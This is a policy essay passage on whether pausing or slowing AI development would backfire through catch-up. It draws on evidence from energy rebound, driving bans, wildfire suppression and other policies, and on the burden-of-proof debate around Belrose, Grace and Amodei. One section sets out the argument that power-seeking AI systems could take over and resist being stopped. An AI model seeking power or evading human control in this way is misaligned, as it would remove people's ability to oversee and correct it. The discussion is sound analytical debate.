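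The commenter whose argument prompted the list replied that the two conditions about unemployment were quite likely, but the two about timing were doubtful. yams had more doubts about unemployment, suggesting that a frightening accident or a popular film might bring about a pause first. yams also thought that existing technology could already automate more than 30% of the work in rich countries if the costs were right, even though no explosion of AI progress seemed near. The commenter put that figure at no more than 1% because the technology was too unreliable, and expected that making it reliable would also bring it closer to automating research.

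Yams's four conditions also cover only one way a pause could backfire. If a government capped the largest training runs after an accident, progress could still surge when the cap ended, even without mass unemployment. A commenter under the LessWrong post *Against "argument from overhang risk"* suggests that a cap on large language models might also do harm by pushing researchers towards designs that are harder to align, though the same commenter thought a pause might prevent some harmful changes to the models. Refuting the four conditions, or showing that they are unlikely to hold together, would not rule out either of these routes.

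But yams also noticed that the original argument had left out a step. If algorithms improve until a pause collapses, the pause has failed, but its opponents still have to show that the world would have done better without it.

### One long model or several crude ones

Yudkowsky expects the product of a long chain of probabilities to come out too low because people are timid about each number. Karnofsky has almost the opposite worry, that it will come out too high because something is missing. He mentions the economist Robin Hanson's argument for signing up for cryonics, which has ten propositions, each with a probability of 50% to 80%. If one of them really deserves 1 in 100,000, or if Hanson has overlooked a condition that is unlikely to hold, the product is far too high. Either error is possible, and careful arithmetic won't show which has occurred.

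GiveWell uses the term *sequence thinking* for basing a decision on a single model of this kind, in which a set of best guesses leads to a conclusion. In *cluster thinking*, the decision-maker considers several perspectives, some of them very crude, and works out which choice each one favors. They then weight each perspective according to how likely its conclusion is to survive further study, regardless of how large an effect it implies.

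An argument that needs every step to be true becomes less likely with each uncertain step added. If it has five independent steps, each with a 60% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 8%. Adding perspectives on the same question can raise confidence, but only if they are independent. If five such perspectives are each right 60% of the time, the majority will be right 68% of the time.

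Karnofsky thinks cluster thinking leads to better decisions, partly because successful forecasters, such as Nate Silver, tend to combine several models and don't let an extreme one dominate. He also imagines a drunk person who has concluded that jumping from a height would have enormous benefits. That person should distrust the reasoning no matter how large the benefits seem, and adjusting the numbers won't help much, because they would be choosing the adjustments while drunk.

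Karnofsky nevertheless sees several strengths in sequence thinking. It makes people state their assumptions, so that others can correct them. It produces ideas that conventional wisdom would have blocked. People who rely on it tend to ask naive questions at first but end up understanding a subject better. In some engineering problems, a chain of reasoning is reliable enough to settle the question on its own. He even thinks the world needs additional sequence thinking more than it needs additional cluster thinking.

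Cluster thinking can encourage conformity, and it is hard to explain. Karnofsky has seen intelligent people give one rather weak reason for a view that he suspects rested on many, and a listener can't tell them from people who have only the one reason. The method also doesn't automatically favour a slowdown. It would limit the weight given to an elaborate model of overhangs, but one of Karnofsky's usual perspectives is that what seems normal is good, and halting a large industry isn't normal.

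### Auditing an argument

A reader can check a long argument by writing down its steps, and the Basel experiments suggest that having the separate numbers in view helps. Each step should be something the conclusion really needs. Here is the catch-up argument against a cap on the largest training runs, with invented numbers:

| Step, assuming the steps above it are true | Chance | Chance of the whole route if this step were certain |
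|---|---|---|
| Chips, money and ideas keep building up at nearly the usual speed | 0.7 | 0.17 |
| Labs use up the backlog within months | 0.4 | 0.29 |
| The burst shortens the period when researchers could learn most | 0.7 | 0.17 |
| What they lose is worth more than the extra time they gained earlier | 0.6 | 0.20 |
| All four | 0.12 | |

Estimating the second number requires imagining a world where the backlog has built up and asking what labs would do there. It also helps to guess the total directly before multiplying. Someone whose direct guess is 40% and whose product is 12% has made a mistake, perhaps by giving the steps probabilities that are too low or by finding the whole story too convincing.

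The cap could also do harm by other routes. If there is a 10% chance that it does so when this route fails, the total chance of harm rises from 12% to about 21%. A supporter of the cap who leaves out these other routes is making the same mistake as Silver.

The right-hand column helps identify which step adds the most doubt. Here it is how quickly labs could use a backlog, since being sure of that would more than double the total. Researchers could partly test this step on small models.

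Two people may give an argument the same overall probability and still disagree about which steps are doubtful. Suppose yams gave the two unemployment conditions 0.3 each and the two timing conditions 0.8 each, while the other commenter gave the unemployment conditions 0.8 each and the timing conditions 0.3 each. Both would put the whole argument at about 6%. If mass unemployment then led to a pause, and the AI responsible was clearly about to automate AI research, yams's figure would rise to 64% and the commenter's only to 9%.

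## How often do policies backfire through their indirect effects?

Anyone who expects by default that indirect effects will undo a policy should be able to name past policies they undid. In 1936 the American sociologist Robert Merton published a short essay, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, on why actions have results that nobody intended. People may know too little, or may assume that what worked before will work again. They may want the immediate result so badly that they don't look beyond it. A public prediction can also turn out false because people change their behaviour in response to it. But Merton warned against equating unforeseen results with unwelcome ones, and he didn't try to estimate how often unforeseen results outweigh the intended one.

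### Why the backfire story is popular

The economist Albert Hirschman used the name *perversity thesis* for the claim that a reform will achieve the opposite of its aim. *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (Hirschman 1988) traces the claim through two centuries. Edmund Burke predicted in 1790 that the French Revolution's rights of man would end in rule by an "ignoble oligarchy". Critics of the English Poor Laws held that relief for the poor produced more poor people, and in 1984 Charles Murray argued much the same about American welfare.

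Hirschman had several reasons to distrust the thesis. It suits people who dislike a reform but can't attack its popular goal, because they can endorse the goal and argue that the reform defeats it. It also flatters whoever puts it forward by making everyone else look ignorant. He also thought it contradicted the idea it came from. The idea of unintended consequences implies that society is hard to predict, but someone who forecasts the exact opposite of the intended result is claiming to predict it very well.

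He didn't deny that reversals happen, but he thought them much rarer than people claim. Some side effects are welcome and get little attention because they cause no problems. Some policies have hardly any side effects. For example, people are unlikely to blind themselves to qualify for a disability benefit. When side effects do reduce a policy's benefit, he expected some of the benefit to remain, partly because governments repeat and adjust their policies and so notice when one is going wrong. That last reason applies poorly to AI, because a legislature can correct a disability benefit every few years, but there may be time for only one serious pause before dangerous AI arrives.

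None of this evidence measures how often policies backfire. Hirschman's best evidence is a single case, a Colombian law of 1936 that was meant to turn tenants into landowners. According to most local accounts, it made landowners evict their tenants. Hirschman studied the historical record and concluded that these accounts were unfair and that the law had done a good deal of good. He also described England's Poor Law of 1834, which was based on the perversity thesis. To avoid encouraging idleness, the law offered relief only in workhouses, which separated families and made inmates wear special clothes. This led to riots and a widespread feeling that there were worse evils than idleness. People who oppose a policy because of its side effects usually recommend another course, which has side effects too.

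In *The Rhetoric of Reaction*, the 1991 book that grew out of the lecture, Hirschman accuses reformers of similar moves and thinks that both sides' habits get in the way of serious debate. He criticises progressives for claiming that failing to act will bring disaster, that a new reform and the older ones will always strengthen each other, and that history is on their side. The ordinary case for slowing AI is a claim of the first type. It may well be true, but anyone who distrusts the catch-up argument because of its form has to be uneasy about this one too.

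### Savings that shrink but survive

The best-measured indirect effect of any policy is probably the *rebound effect* in energy use. Somebody who buys a more efficient car can drive further for the same money, and often does. *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy* (Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner, 2015) gives the example of an air conditioner that uses 100 kilowatt-hours a year. A more efficient model should save 10 kilowatt-hours, but if the owner runs it more and uses an extra 1, the rebound is 10%. If the rebound is above 100%, energy use rises, a reversal that energy economists call "backfire".

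In the studies Gillingham and colleagues consider most reliable, people use a product more when it becomes more efficient, which cancels between 5% and 40% of the energy saving, and usually no more than 25%. Spending the saved money on other things that need energy brings the total for consumers to around 20% to 40%. Lower demand also makes fuel cheaper for everybody else, which in the oil market might cancel another 20% to 30%. This price effect can't raise total energy use above its old level by itself, because the price would then rise above its old level too, leaving no reason to use more. Gillingham and colleagues don't expect the whole rebound to exceed 60% in most cases, and they find little support for backfire.

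Later reviews found a higher rebound. *How to Explain the Huge Differences in Rebound Estimates* (Schütt, Jacksohn and colleagues, 2025) combined 1,118 estimates from 43 studies and found an average household rebound of 41% to 52%. Brockway (2021) reviewed studies of whole economies. The average rebound was 58% in 21 studies that used one standard kind of simulation and 71% in 12 that used other methods.

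Four of these 33 studies, or about 12%, clearly found a reversal. Three were among the 12 studies that weren't simulations, though one of those found it in China and not in Britain or the United States. The fourth, one of the 21 simulations, put the rebound in Scotland above 100% for improvements across all industries. Two more simulations found a reversal in particular industries. The individual estimates are shaky, since several simulations that normally show a partial offset show a reversal under different assumptions. Gillingham and colleagues distrust such simulations in general, because the result depends so heavily on how easily the modeller lets firms replace other inputs with energy.

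Scotland's rebound was about 130%, whereas a similar model of the whole United Kingdom gave about 30%. Brockway attributes most of the difference to exports. Scotland sells a lot of electricity to England and Wales, so when efficiency made Scottish power cheaper, that large market could buy more of it. The United Kingdom as a whole had no comparable export market.

Whether a policy backfires also depends on what is measured. In one model of a Scandinavian country, more efficient homes reduced the country's energy use, with a rebound of about 40%, but increased its carbon emissions. Emissions rose because the electricity that homes saved had been fairly clean, while some of the extra activity elsewhere was dirtier.

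In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman made a similar argument about road safety. He claimed that American car safety rules had not reduced deaths overall, because drivers who felt safer took more risks and killed more pedestrians. In 2003 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav tested this idea with data on seat belt use in each American state. Deaths fell as seat belt use rose, and they found no significant evidence that belts made people drive less carefully. But the fall was much smaller than the government's road safety agency had assumed. A policy can therefore disappoint because the forecast of its direct effect was too high, even if it has no indirect effect.

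### Where the gain disappeared

Gillingham and colleagues describe a Mexican programme that paid households to replace old appliances. Electricity use fell by only 7% after a household got a new refrigerator, and it rose after a household got a new air conditioner. The air conditioner result is one of the clearest reversals anyone has measured. The new appliances may have been larger or quieter, which would have made people want to use them more.

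A more famous example is Mexico City's driving ban, which since 1989 has kept most cars off the road one weekday a week, according to the last digit of the licence plate. At first it applied to 2.3 million vehicles, or 460,000 each weekday. *The Effect of Driving Restrictions on Air Quality in Mexico City* (Davis, 2008) used frequent readings from pollution monitors and found no evidence that the ban had reduced any of the pollutants it examined. The number of vehicles in circulation had gone up.

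Resources' *Driving Restriction and Air Quality in Mexico City* explains how drivers got around the city's driving ban. They could buy a second car with a different last digit on its license plate, and most of the additional cars were used ones that polluted heavily. They could also take a taxi, often an old Volkswagen Beetle, which the ban didn't cover, or drive late at night or on weekends, when pollution rose relative to weekdays. Weekday pollution stayed the same, so the ban failed but did not measurably backfire, though it cost drivers over $300 million a year. The city later extended the ban to Saturdays, which was forecast to cut that day's vehicle emissions by at least 15%. Davis (2017), in *Saturday Driving Restrictions Fail to Improve Air Quality in Mexico City*, found virtually no effect on eight major pollutants.

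Other cities have done better. By 2021 researchers had published forty estimates of how such bans affect pollution or congestion. Twenty found a reduction, eleven had mixed results, and nine found no effect or an increase. Studies of Beijing generally find that its ban worked, and Mexico City is the only place where studies consistently find that the ban didn't work.

Even there, the second car may not be the main reason. A comparison with other Mexican cities found that car registrations in the capital grew no faster than elsewhere after the ban began. In a later survey, only 1.2% of the capital's households had two or more cars likely to fall under the ban. Most of the cars the ban covered were used on only two or three weekdays, so their owners could move a trip to another day.

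People sometimes respond to a restriction before it applies to them. The U.S. Endangered Species Act makes it illegal to kill a protected animal or damage its habitat. The red-cockaded woodpecker lives in old pine forest, so a landowner who lets pines grow old may attract woodpeckers and lose the right to cut the trees. In *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, Lueck and Michael (2003) examined whether landowners in North Carolina were destroying such habitat before any birds arrived. According to the Cato Institute (2003), they had data on more than 1,000 forest plots, and theirs was the only systematic study of a practice that was the subject of many anecdotes.

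In a follow-up, Lueck and Michael (2004) report that in the 1980s landowners cut their trees younger where restrictions were more likely, but data from the 1990s show little sign of this. In *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting*, Zhang found that owners near woodpecker habitat were especially likely to cut their trees, and to cut all of them when they did. In the national forests of the Pacific Northwest, where the government owns the land, the law reduced logging as intended.

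These studies measure timber cutting, not woodpecker numbers, so they don't show that the birds would have been better off without the law. *Preemptive Habitat Destruction and the Endangered Species Act* (Michael 1998) found that timber companies cut early and other private owners did not. AI developers are more like the timber companies, since they plan years ahead and have a lot of money at stake.

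### Putting out fires

The closest natural parallel to an overhang is a forest where people put out every fire. Dead wood that small fires would have burned stays on the ground, so a later fire has more to burn. Foresters call this the *fire suppression paradox*. *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change* (Kreider, Higuera and colleagues, 2024) describes a separate problem, which it calls the *suppression bias*. Firefighters can put out mild fires but not extreme ones, so the fires that remain are mostly extreme, even if no extra fuel has built up.

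To isolate this bias, they simulated millions of fires under several policies, with the same ignitions and weather for each. Compared with no suppression, maximum suppression more than doubled the share of the average fire's area that burned at high severity. It raised average severity as much as 102 years of drying from climate change would. With maximum suppression, the largest 1% of fires accounted for 91% of the burned area, compared with 4% without suppression. As the climate dried, the area burned doubled every 14 years with maximum suppression and every 39 years without it.

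The total area burned was still smaller with suppression than without, so those figures aren't a clear case of backfire. The burned area grew faster with suppression because it started from a much lower level. If suppression doubles the share of burned land that burns severely but cuts the total burned area by more than half, less land burns severely overall. *How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes* describes simulations of Mediterranean landscapes in which strong, active firefighting reduced the burned area by up to about 89%, while a more opportunistic strategy reduced it by about 10%.

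Kreider and colleagues didn't test the effect that most resembles an AI overhang, which is that putting out a fire leaves more fuel for later ones. In their model, no fire affects any later one. They did run the same fires with different amounts of fuel on the ground, using an estimate of how quickly suppression adds to it. The burned area doubled after 94 years of that build-up when nobody fought the fires, and after 19 years under maximum suppression. But these comparisons always give both policies the same amount of fuel, so they can't show whether a forest burns more after a century of suppression than it would if people had left the fires alone. Kreider and colleagues think that including the build-up would make suppression look worse, which seems right, but they don't say by how much.

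They also tried a policy of letting mild fires spread and fighting intense ones harder. This made the average fire slightly less severe than with no suppression, and the burned area grew more slowly than under any other policy. Firefighters often couldn't do this safely near houses, and extreme fires would still escape them, but the result suggests that much of the harm from fire suppression comes from the choice of which fires to put out. An AI slowdown that only careful developers obeyed could do similar harm by leaving frontier development to less careful ones, even if no chips had been stockpiled.

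### Rushing to beat a limit

An overhang produces a burst of activity after a limit ends, but a burst can also come before the limit begins. In 2008 the German economist Hans-Werner Sinn argued that climate policies which tighten over time could speed up global warming, an idea that became known as the *green paradox*. Owners of oil and coal who expect to sell less in future have a reason to sell more now, which lowers today's price and raises today's emissions.

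Suppose an oil company plans to sell 50 barrels this decade and 50 in the next, and the government announces that it will cap the next decade's sales at 20. If the company brings forward 10 of the 30 barrels it can no longer sell later, total sales fall to 80 and the policy loses a third of its effect. If it brings forward all 30, total sales stay at 100 and the warming starts sooner. The company can't sell more than 100 unless it finds more oil. Whether selling all 30 early counts as a reversal depends on how much it matters that the emissions come sooner.

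The few good tests of Sinn's theory have found small effects. A 1990 American law limited sulphur dioxide from power stations starting in 1995. Corrado Di Maria, Ian Lange and Edwin van der Werf found that the price of coal fell in the years between, as the theory predicts, but found no evidence that power stations burned more high-sulphur coal. They thought market conditions and other regulations had prevented it. Derek Lemoine studied the collapse of a climate bill in the US Senate in 2010. He estimated that companies' expectation that the bill would pass had added about 12 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, roughly 0.2% of annual US emissions. The paradox seems to be real, but in these two cases it was far too small to defeat a serious policy.

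An AI pause announced months in advance would give developers the same incentive. Labs might start their biggest training runs early or buy chips while they still could, as Chinese companies reportedly did with memory chips before US export controls. How much they could bring forward would depend on the chips and power available at short notice.

### What separates a reversal from an offset

The cases differ in whether something builds up, how easily people could get round the limit, and how narrow or temporary it was:

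| Case | What builds up | Ways round it | Gaps in the limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy efficiency | nothing | use the product more | no limit on use | about half the saving lost |
| Seat belts | nothing | drive less carefully | few | fewer deaths |
| Mexico City's ban | nothing | other days, taxis, second cars | one day a week, taxis exempt | no cleaner air |
| Woodpeckers on private land | timber | cut early | none until the birds arrive | earlier cutting in the 1980s |
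| National forests | timber | hardly any | few | less logging |
| Wildfire suppression | dead wood | none needed | fails against extreme fires | less area burned, but more severely |
| Future limits on coal | coal in the ground | sell early | starts years later | small early increase |

In the AI debate, people most often point to a stock that builds up under a limit, but that doesn't seem to be enough to make a policy backfire. By itself, the buildup can at most undo the reduction in activity that the limit achieved. It does harm mainly by concentrating the activity, as with severe fires, or by moving it to a worse time.

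Easy substitution appears to matter more. Mexico City's ban failed without any stock because drivers had many other ways to make the same trip. The Scottish reversal also depended on a large market for cheap power next door. A substitute can cause a reversal only if it is worse than what it replaces. Switching from a fairly new car to an old Beetle taxi adds pollution, but taking the underground doesn't.

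Narrow and temporary limits make both problems worse. If a limit covers one weekday, or one kind of landowner, there is usually something just outside it. If people know when it will start or stop, they can act early or wait. A cap on the largest training runs with a fixed end date has all three features. Chips and ideas build up, developers can switch to smaller runs or to other countries, and everyone knows when to be ready. A limit on chip production would have fewer gaps, though it would be harder to bring about. (People can design a slowdown with this in mind.)

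This pattern comes from a handful of cases whose outcomes were already known, and other patterns would probably fit them equally well. The contrast between private land and national forests is more convincing than the rest, because the same law had different effects depending on whether the owner had a reason to get around it. But the comparison involves different birds and different parts of the country, which could also explain the different effects.

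### The famous failures

People hear much more often about policies that backfired than about policies that mostly worked. One example is the story that drivers in Mexico City bought second cars to get around a licence-plate ban. Of 235 academic papers that mention such bans, 145 give second cars as a reason why the bans fail or might fail. Only nine present any evidence about it, and their results are mixed, so the story is less well established than its repetition suggests.

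The bias can also run the other way. Governments tend to drop proposals that look certain to backfire, which leaves researchers to study the ones that somebody expected to work. The share of reversals could be higher among all proposed policies. Short studies may also miss slow indirect effects. *The Rebound Effect in Road Transport*, which covers 76 studies, puts the direct rebound at 12% in the short run and 32% in the long run, because people need time to change their cars and habits. Jeffrey Heninger didn't find overhangs in other technologies, but this is weak evidence here because so few of his cases had an interruption to study.

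The evidence on energy efficiency has fewer of these problems, because researchers measured the rebound in many cases where nothing dramatic had happened. Their measurements also give a rough idea of what to put into Karnofsky's formula. In the earlier example, expecting to lose half of the direct benefit was enough to turn the case for the slowdown into a tie.

Across the 33 economy-wide studies, the average loss is about 60%, which by itself makes the slowdown look worse. But the studies also suggest that the loss varies much less than the example assumed. If about 12% of cases are reversals and the rest follow a bell curve, the standard deviation is about 0.35 rather than 1. A narrower prior gives a rough estimate of harm less influence, so the estimated harm of 2 shrinks to about 0.64. Subtracting that from the discounted benefit of 0.8 leaves the slowdown with a net benefit of about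 0.16.

That is a small margin, and it depends on treating AI like household appliances and factories. A more efficient appliance makes energy cheaper to use, while a slowdown forbids something people still want to do, so they may try harder to get round it. Driving bans are more like a slowdown in that respect, but most of the forty estimates of their effects don't separate the direct effect from people's response. The energy studies do rule out the strong form of the objection, that indirect effects are usually too small to matter. Economists have measured indirect effects best in energy use, where they typically cancel about half of the gain.

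## Which course is the default, and who bears the burden?

With the energy studies as a guide, the slowdown in the worked example came out ahead by only about 0.16. Suppose people should depart from the default only for an expected gain of at least 0.5. If slowing down is the default, nothing in the example comes close to justifying carrying on instead. If carrying on is the default, a gain of 0.16 is too small to justify slowing down. So the same evidence supports either course, depending on which one is the default, and people who argue about AI assume different defaults.

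### Belrose's case against a pause

Governments don't pause most new technologies. AI researcher Nora Belrose infers from this that the burden of proof is on people who want to pause AI, and that they should ask for a moratorium only if its benefits would clearly and significantly outweigh its drawbacks. The argument appears in *AI pause will likely backfire*, Belrose's essay for the 2023 debate on pausing AI.

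She expects a pause to do harm in three ways. Safety researchers make progress by trying ideas on real systems and correcting what goes wrong, and a pause would have confined them to models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought was already well aligned. Before GPT-3 came out in 2020, they had nothing like a general AI to study, and she thinks the theoretical work they did instead achieved very little and may have misled people. (A critic replied that this doesn't show the newer methods work. If alignment is as hard as the theorists believed, they were always likely to fail.)

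The second harm is an overhang. Belrose expected the computing power that a given sum buys to keep doubling every two and a half years, so it would grow 16-fold over a ten-year pause. The opponent of a pause who predicted a 32,000-fold jump expected chips to improve 64-fold in three years, so people who agree there would be an overhang can disagree widely about its size. The third harm is that research would move underground, or to countries with looser rules.

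Belrose compares continuing AI development with the pause that governments would actually enact, which she expects to leave out some countries and all hardware research. *AI pause will likely backfire* lists ten likely consequences of such a pause, including illegal labs that rent chips abroad, careless researchers going to work for foreign companies, a culture war over when to lift the pause, and possibly a shooting war. A critic complained that nobody in the debate was proposing this, because they wanted national limits as a step towards an international agreement. She answered that they couldn't assume national limits would lead to one.

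Nearly all ten consequences depend on how other people respond to the pause, and she gives no probabilities for them. She says that some are probably wrong but that the picture as a whole is plausible. That may be enough if supporters of a pause bear the burden of proof. But if opponents bear it, she is offering ten plausible indirect harms without probabilities, which is the kind of case that people who call such arguments too clever by half refuse to accept. Her argument therefore depends heavily on her opening remark about who bears the burden.

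### Is the case for AI risk too clever as well?

Opponents of a slowdown can also turn the objection against the case for slowing down, because the fear that AI will kill everyone is itself the conclusion of a long theoretical argument. The argument is roughly that people will build systems much more capable than themselves, training won't reliably give those systems the intended goals, power is useful for almost any goal, and nobody will be able to stop a system that seeks it. Opponents can fairly ask why this argument should justify halting an industry if an untested argument can't justify giving up a sensible course.

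Dario Amodei made a similar complaint in a 2026 essay. He argues that people who predict AI will inevitably destroy humanity have mistaken a vague argument about incentives for a proof. He thinks people who don't build AI systems every day badly underestimate "how easy it is for clean-sounding stories to end up being wrong". He says the theory assumes that a model single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal, whereas his company's researchers find that models are much more psychologically complicated.

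One reader replied that the usefulness of power is a fact about the world, well supported in economics, biology and computer security. Today's AI systems may not seek power, but they also aren't very powerful, so they don't refute the theory. Amodei has his own, milder account of how AI might come to seek power. The same reader called it an overly detailed just-so story, and thought it convenient that Anthropic was mostly prepared to catch the dangers it described. And even if one company built a capable system that didn't seek power, somebody else could build a stronger one that did.

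Another reader defended Amodei. A programming system might recognise that taking over the world would improve its chances of finishing a piece of software and still just write the software, because its training shaped it to write code rather than to maximise the chance that the code exists. People, too, often find no fault in an argument for doing something drastic and still have no motivation to act on it. But the reader added that this defence wasn't strong enough to justify the risk of building a human-level AI. A third reader doubted that findings from economics carry over at all until somebody measures how well the theory fits.

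Amodei's complaint is strongest against people who claim certainty. The case for slowing down requires only a substantial chance of catastrophe. Amodei himself called for a deliberate slowdown later the same year.

The comparison with AI risk also supports the catch-up argument less than it seems to, because the catch-up argument depends on AI being dangerous too. If AI is harmless, so is a burst of progress after a pause. Suppose a slowdown would remove a tenth of the risk of catastrophe by giving researchers more time, and catch-up would restore half of that. The slowdown would then remove a twentieth of the risk on net, whether the risk is 50% or 5%. Doubts about AI risk shrink the benefit of the slowdown and the harm from catch-up in the same proportion, so they can't change which is larger.

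Doubts about AI risk matter when a slowdown has harms that don't depend on AI being dangerous, such as delayed cures or the powers a government would need to enforce a ban. Suppose those harms are as bad as one percentage point of catastrophe, and the slowdown removes a twentieth of the risk. If the risk is 50%, the slowdown reduces it by 2.5 points and is worth it. If the risk is 5%, the slowdown reduces it by only a quarter of a point and isn't. So the charge that AI risk is just another clever story helps the case made by Barnett, who worries about the cures, and Belrose, who worries about the enforcement. It doesn't help someone who accepts the danger and fears only catch-up.

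Catch-up can also be tested more safely than the claim that a superintelligence would kill people. During the 2023 debate, somebody asked what to do with a claim that nobody can test. One answer was to test it only if the test is worth its risks, and otherwise to rely on less direct evidence. Building a superintelligence to see whether it kills people is not a good test. Belrose objected that people still need some reason to expect a fundamentally new kind of danger, since otherwise they can make up anything they like. Another participant worried that if people declare a question beyond the reach of evidence, they can only fight about it. These worries are reasonable, but they apply less to catch-up, because small-scale tests of it would be cheap and fairly safe. It therefore seems fair to ask people who rely on the catch-up argument for more evidence than they have produced.

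### "Good things are good"

Some people distrust any argument that we shouldn't do something good because others would respond badly. That distrust is hard to apply consistently, as an exchange on LessWrong shows.

Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, distinguishes two kinds of safety problem. Company leaders and politicians can understand *legible* problems and are unlikely to allow a system's release while these remain unsolved. They may allow its release with *illegible* problems unsolved, because they don't understand them. Dai argues that solving the legible problems brings the release forward and leaves less time for the illegible ones, so ordinary safety research can do harm.

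A commenter said the argument made them suspicious because it fits a pattern in which people oppose a plainly good change on the grounds that others will respond by doing something bad. The standard reply is that "good things are good", and a more sophisticated one is to address the bad response itself. The commenter was only explaining the suspicion and didn't necessarily endorse either reply.

The answer was that the usual argument against *capabilities research*, meaning work that makes AI more powerful, looks very similar. The commenter thought capabilities research was different because it directly builds something dangerous, so the harm depends less on other people's bad decisions. But a theoretical advance doesn't build anything by itself, and even a finished system does harm only if somebody releases it too early or fails to secure it. Capabilities researchers could also use the slogan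 themselves. They could say that everybody wants AI that is both safe and capable, so they will work on capability and trust others to work on safety.

The commenter's distinction is real but a matter of degree. It seems more useful to ask whether the argument depends on people changing their behaviour. The case against capabilities research mostly depends on companies continuing to release what they build, whereas Dai's argument depends on leaders holding back while they can see a problem and relaxing once somebody solves it. Another commenter doubted that leaders do hold back, pointing out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler".

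By this measure the catch-up argument does fairly well. It depends on labs using the best chips and ideas available to them, which they already do. Belrose's prediction of war between countries that pause and countries that don't depends on a much bigger change in behavior. So people can't dismiss the two together just because both depend on how somebody responds.

### Four ways to choose a default

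Belrose treats the absence of a pause as the status quo, and legally it was. But if AI is advancing quickly, the world will change even under the same laws, and a pause would preserve more of the present situation than continuing would. Both sides can therefore claim to be defending the status quo.

Belrose's comparison with other technologies also depends on which ones she counts. One commenter replied that most technologies carry practically no risk of catastrophe, so they can't set the rule for one that might cause one. Grace's list of valuable technologies that people have held back suggests that caution is normal when a technology looks dangerous. Grace also notes that campaigning for slower AI means obstructing someone else's project, which can feel as if it needs more proof than pursuing one's own. That feeling may explain why so many people accept Belrose's starting point, though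 it doesn't show that they are wrong to accept it.

Another participant in the 2023 debate thought that making developers prove AI safe assumes the point in dispute, and that such a rule would have stifled much past innovation. Somebody suggested dividing the burden, so that people worried about a technology must first show that it could be dangerous in principle, and its makers must then show that each product is safe. On this view, nobody should have had to wait for Hiroshima before asking the builders of nuclear weapons about accidents. The objector accepted this but thought it supported a regulator that checks each new system, not a general pause. A supporter of a moratorium replied that the two proposals differed mostly in wording, because a moratorium "until it is safe" lets developers go ahead once they can prove their system safe.

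American drug law has worked in roughly this way since 1938, when Congress began to require companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. A poisonous medicine had killed about a hundred people the year before. Dividing the burden this way for AI leaves open how much evidence of danger is enough to shift it to the makers, and people disagree about that as much as about a pause.

**Ordinary morality.** Most people accept that you shouldn't build something that may well kill your neighbours, even if it may also cure them. The default is therefore fairly clear for an AI company or its employees. It is less clear for a legislator, because most people also think governments need a good reason to stop others from doing their work. Barnett's argument about deaths from disease has less force on this view, since failing to save someone is usually less bad than killing them. But a government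 that bans the research would be preventing a rescue, which many people consider worse than failing to carry one out.

A pause is reversible because a government can lift it, whereas nobody can recall an AI that has taken over. Katja Grace compares people who fear a permanent stop to someone on fire who doesn't want you to put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She thinks people with this fear must believe that people today are far more capable of acting than people in future will be.

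Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) divides past moratoriums into those that were soon lifted and those that became indefinite bans. Researchers soon lifted the 1974 halt on recombinant DNA, and the US government later lifted its 2014 halt on funding research that makes viruses more dangerous. The halts on above-ground nuclear tests and human cloning became lasting bans. If supporters of a pause answer the catch-up argument by saying that temporary bans tend to last, as Jeffrey Heninger does, they can't also reassure people that a pause would soon be over. They can still argue that people could repeal a lasting ban, such as the one on cloning, but couldn't undo extinction.

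None of this answers the catch-up argument, since a catastrophe brought on by a pause would be as permanent as any other.

In November 2026 Grace argued that the harm from regulating AI too much is minuscule compared with the harm from regulating it too little. She puts badly designed rules in the same category as excessive ones, because they usually slow AI by accident. Her argument is persuasive if delay is the worst that a slowdown can do, but people who believe the catch-up argument deny that.

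Belrose has a different worst case in mind, permanent worldwide tyranny. In a note at the top of *AI pause will likely backfire*, she says that even a global pause that worked would be harmful on balance, because enforcing it would raise that risk. In the discussion, she put the chance of tyranny at 30% to 40% if such a pause worked, and the risk of catastrophe from failed alignment at 1% to 2%. On those figures, a 5% chance of a working global pause would mean a 1.5% to 2% risk of tyranny, about as large as the whole risk from misaligned AI. A critic asked whether she meant a world body with its own army or an ordinary treaty with inspections, and pointed out that decades of limits on nuclear weapons hadn't produced a world dictatorship. She gave the treaty some chance of working, but thought a pause would very probably need the world body.

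Each side can name a disaster that the other side's policy might cause. To choose between the policies, people have to estimate how likely each disaster is, and a default was meant to make that estimate unnecessary.

### The reversal test

In 2006, Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the *reversal test* as a way to detect bias towards the status quo. If someone thinks it would be bad to increase some quantity, we ask them whether it would also be bad to decrease it. If they say yes, they have to explain why the present level happens to be about right, and if they can't, they may simply be attached to what exists. Bostrom and Ord were writing about human intelligence, which many people don't want anyone to raise or lower artificially.

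Someone who opposes slowing AI because progress would catch up later should also ask whether speeding it up now would be good, since that would use up the backlog early. If they oppose that too, they are saying that the present speed is close to the best one. That would be quite a coincidence, because commercial rivalry and the supply of chips set the present speed, and nobody chose it for safety.

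Paul Christiano was wary of changing the speed of AI progress in either direction. On his middle guesses about catch-up and the value of late time, a small change either way gains nothing and interfering has its own downsides, so leaving the speed alone is reasonable. But this argument holds only for guesses close to his.

Supporters of a slowdown pass this version of the test easily, since they think slower is better and faster is worse. They should still be able to say how much delay is enough. If two years would be good, they need a reason why twenty wouldn't be better, such as safety research making little further progress after a certain point.

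A harder test for both sides is to change the starting point. Suppose governments have licensed all large AI projects since 2015, and somebody now proposes to abolish the licences. If Belrose's default is the status quo, the burden of proof falls on the person who wants to abolish them. If she would still put it on those who want to keep them, her real default is that people should be free to build things unless there is a strong reason to stop them. A supporter of a pause who demands proof from AI companies today, and would also demand it from the person who wants to abolish the licences, is assuming that nobody should build something so dangerous without showing that it is safe, rather than relying on the status quo. Both positions are respectable, but neither follows from how many technologies governments have paused.

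Bostrom and Ord also describe a *double reversal test*. Suppose a cheap new chip is about to double the speed of AI progress, and a government limits chip sales to keep the speed where it was. Then the new chip turns out faulty, so the limit will halve the speed instead. Somebody who would keep the limit thinks slower progress is better, and should also want a limit today. Somebody who supported the limit but would now repeal it has to explain why the old speed is better than both a faster and a slower one.

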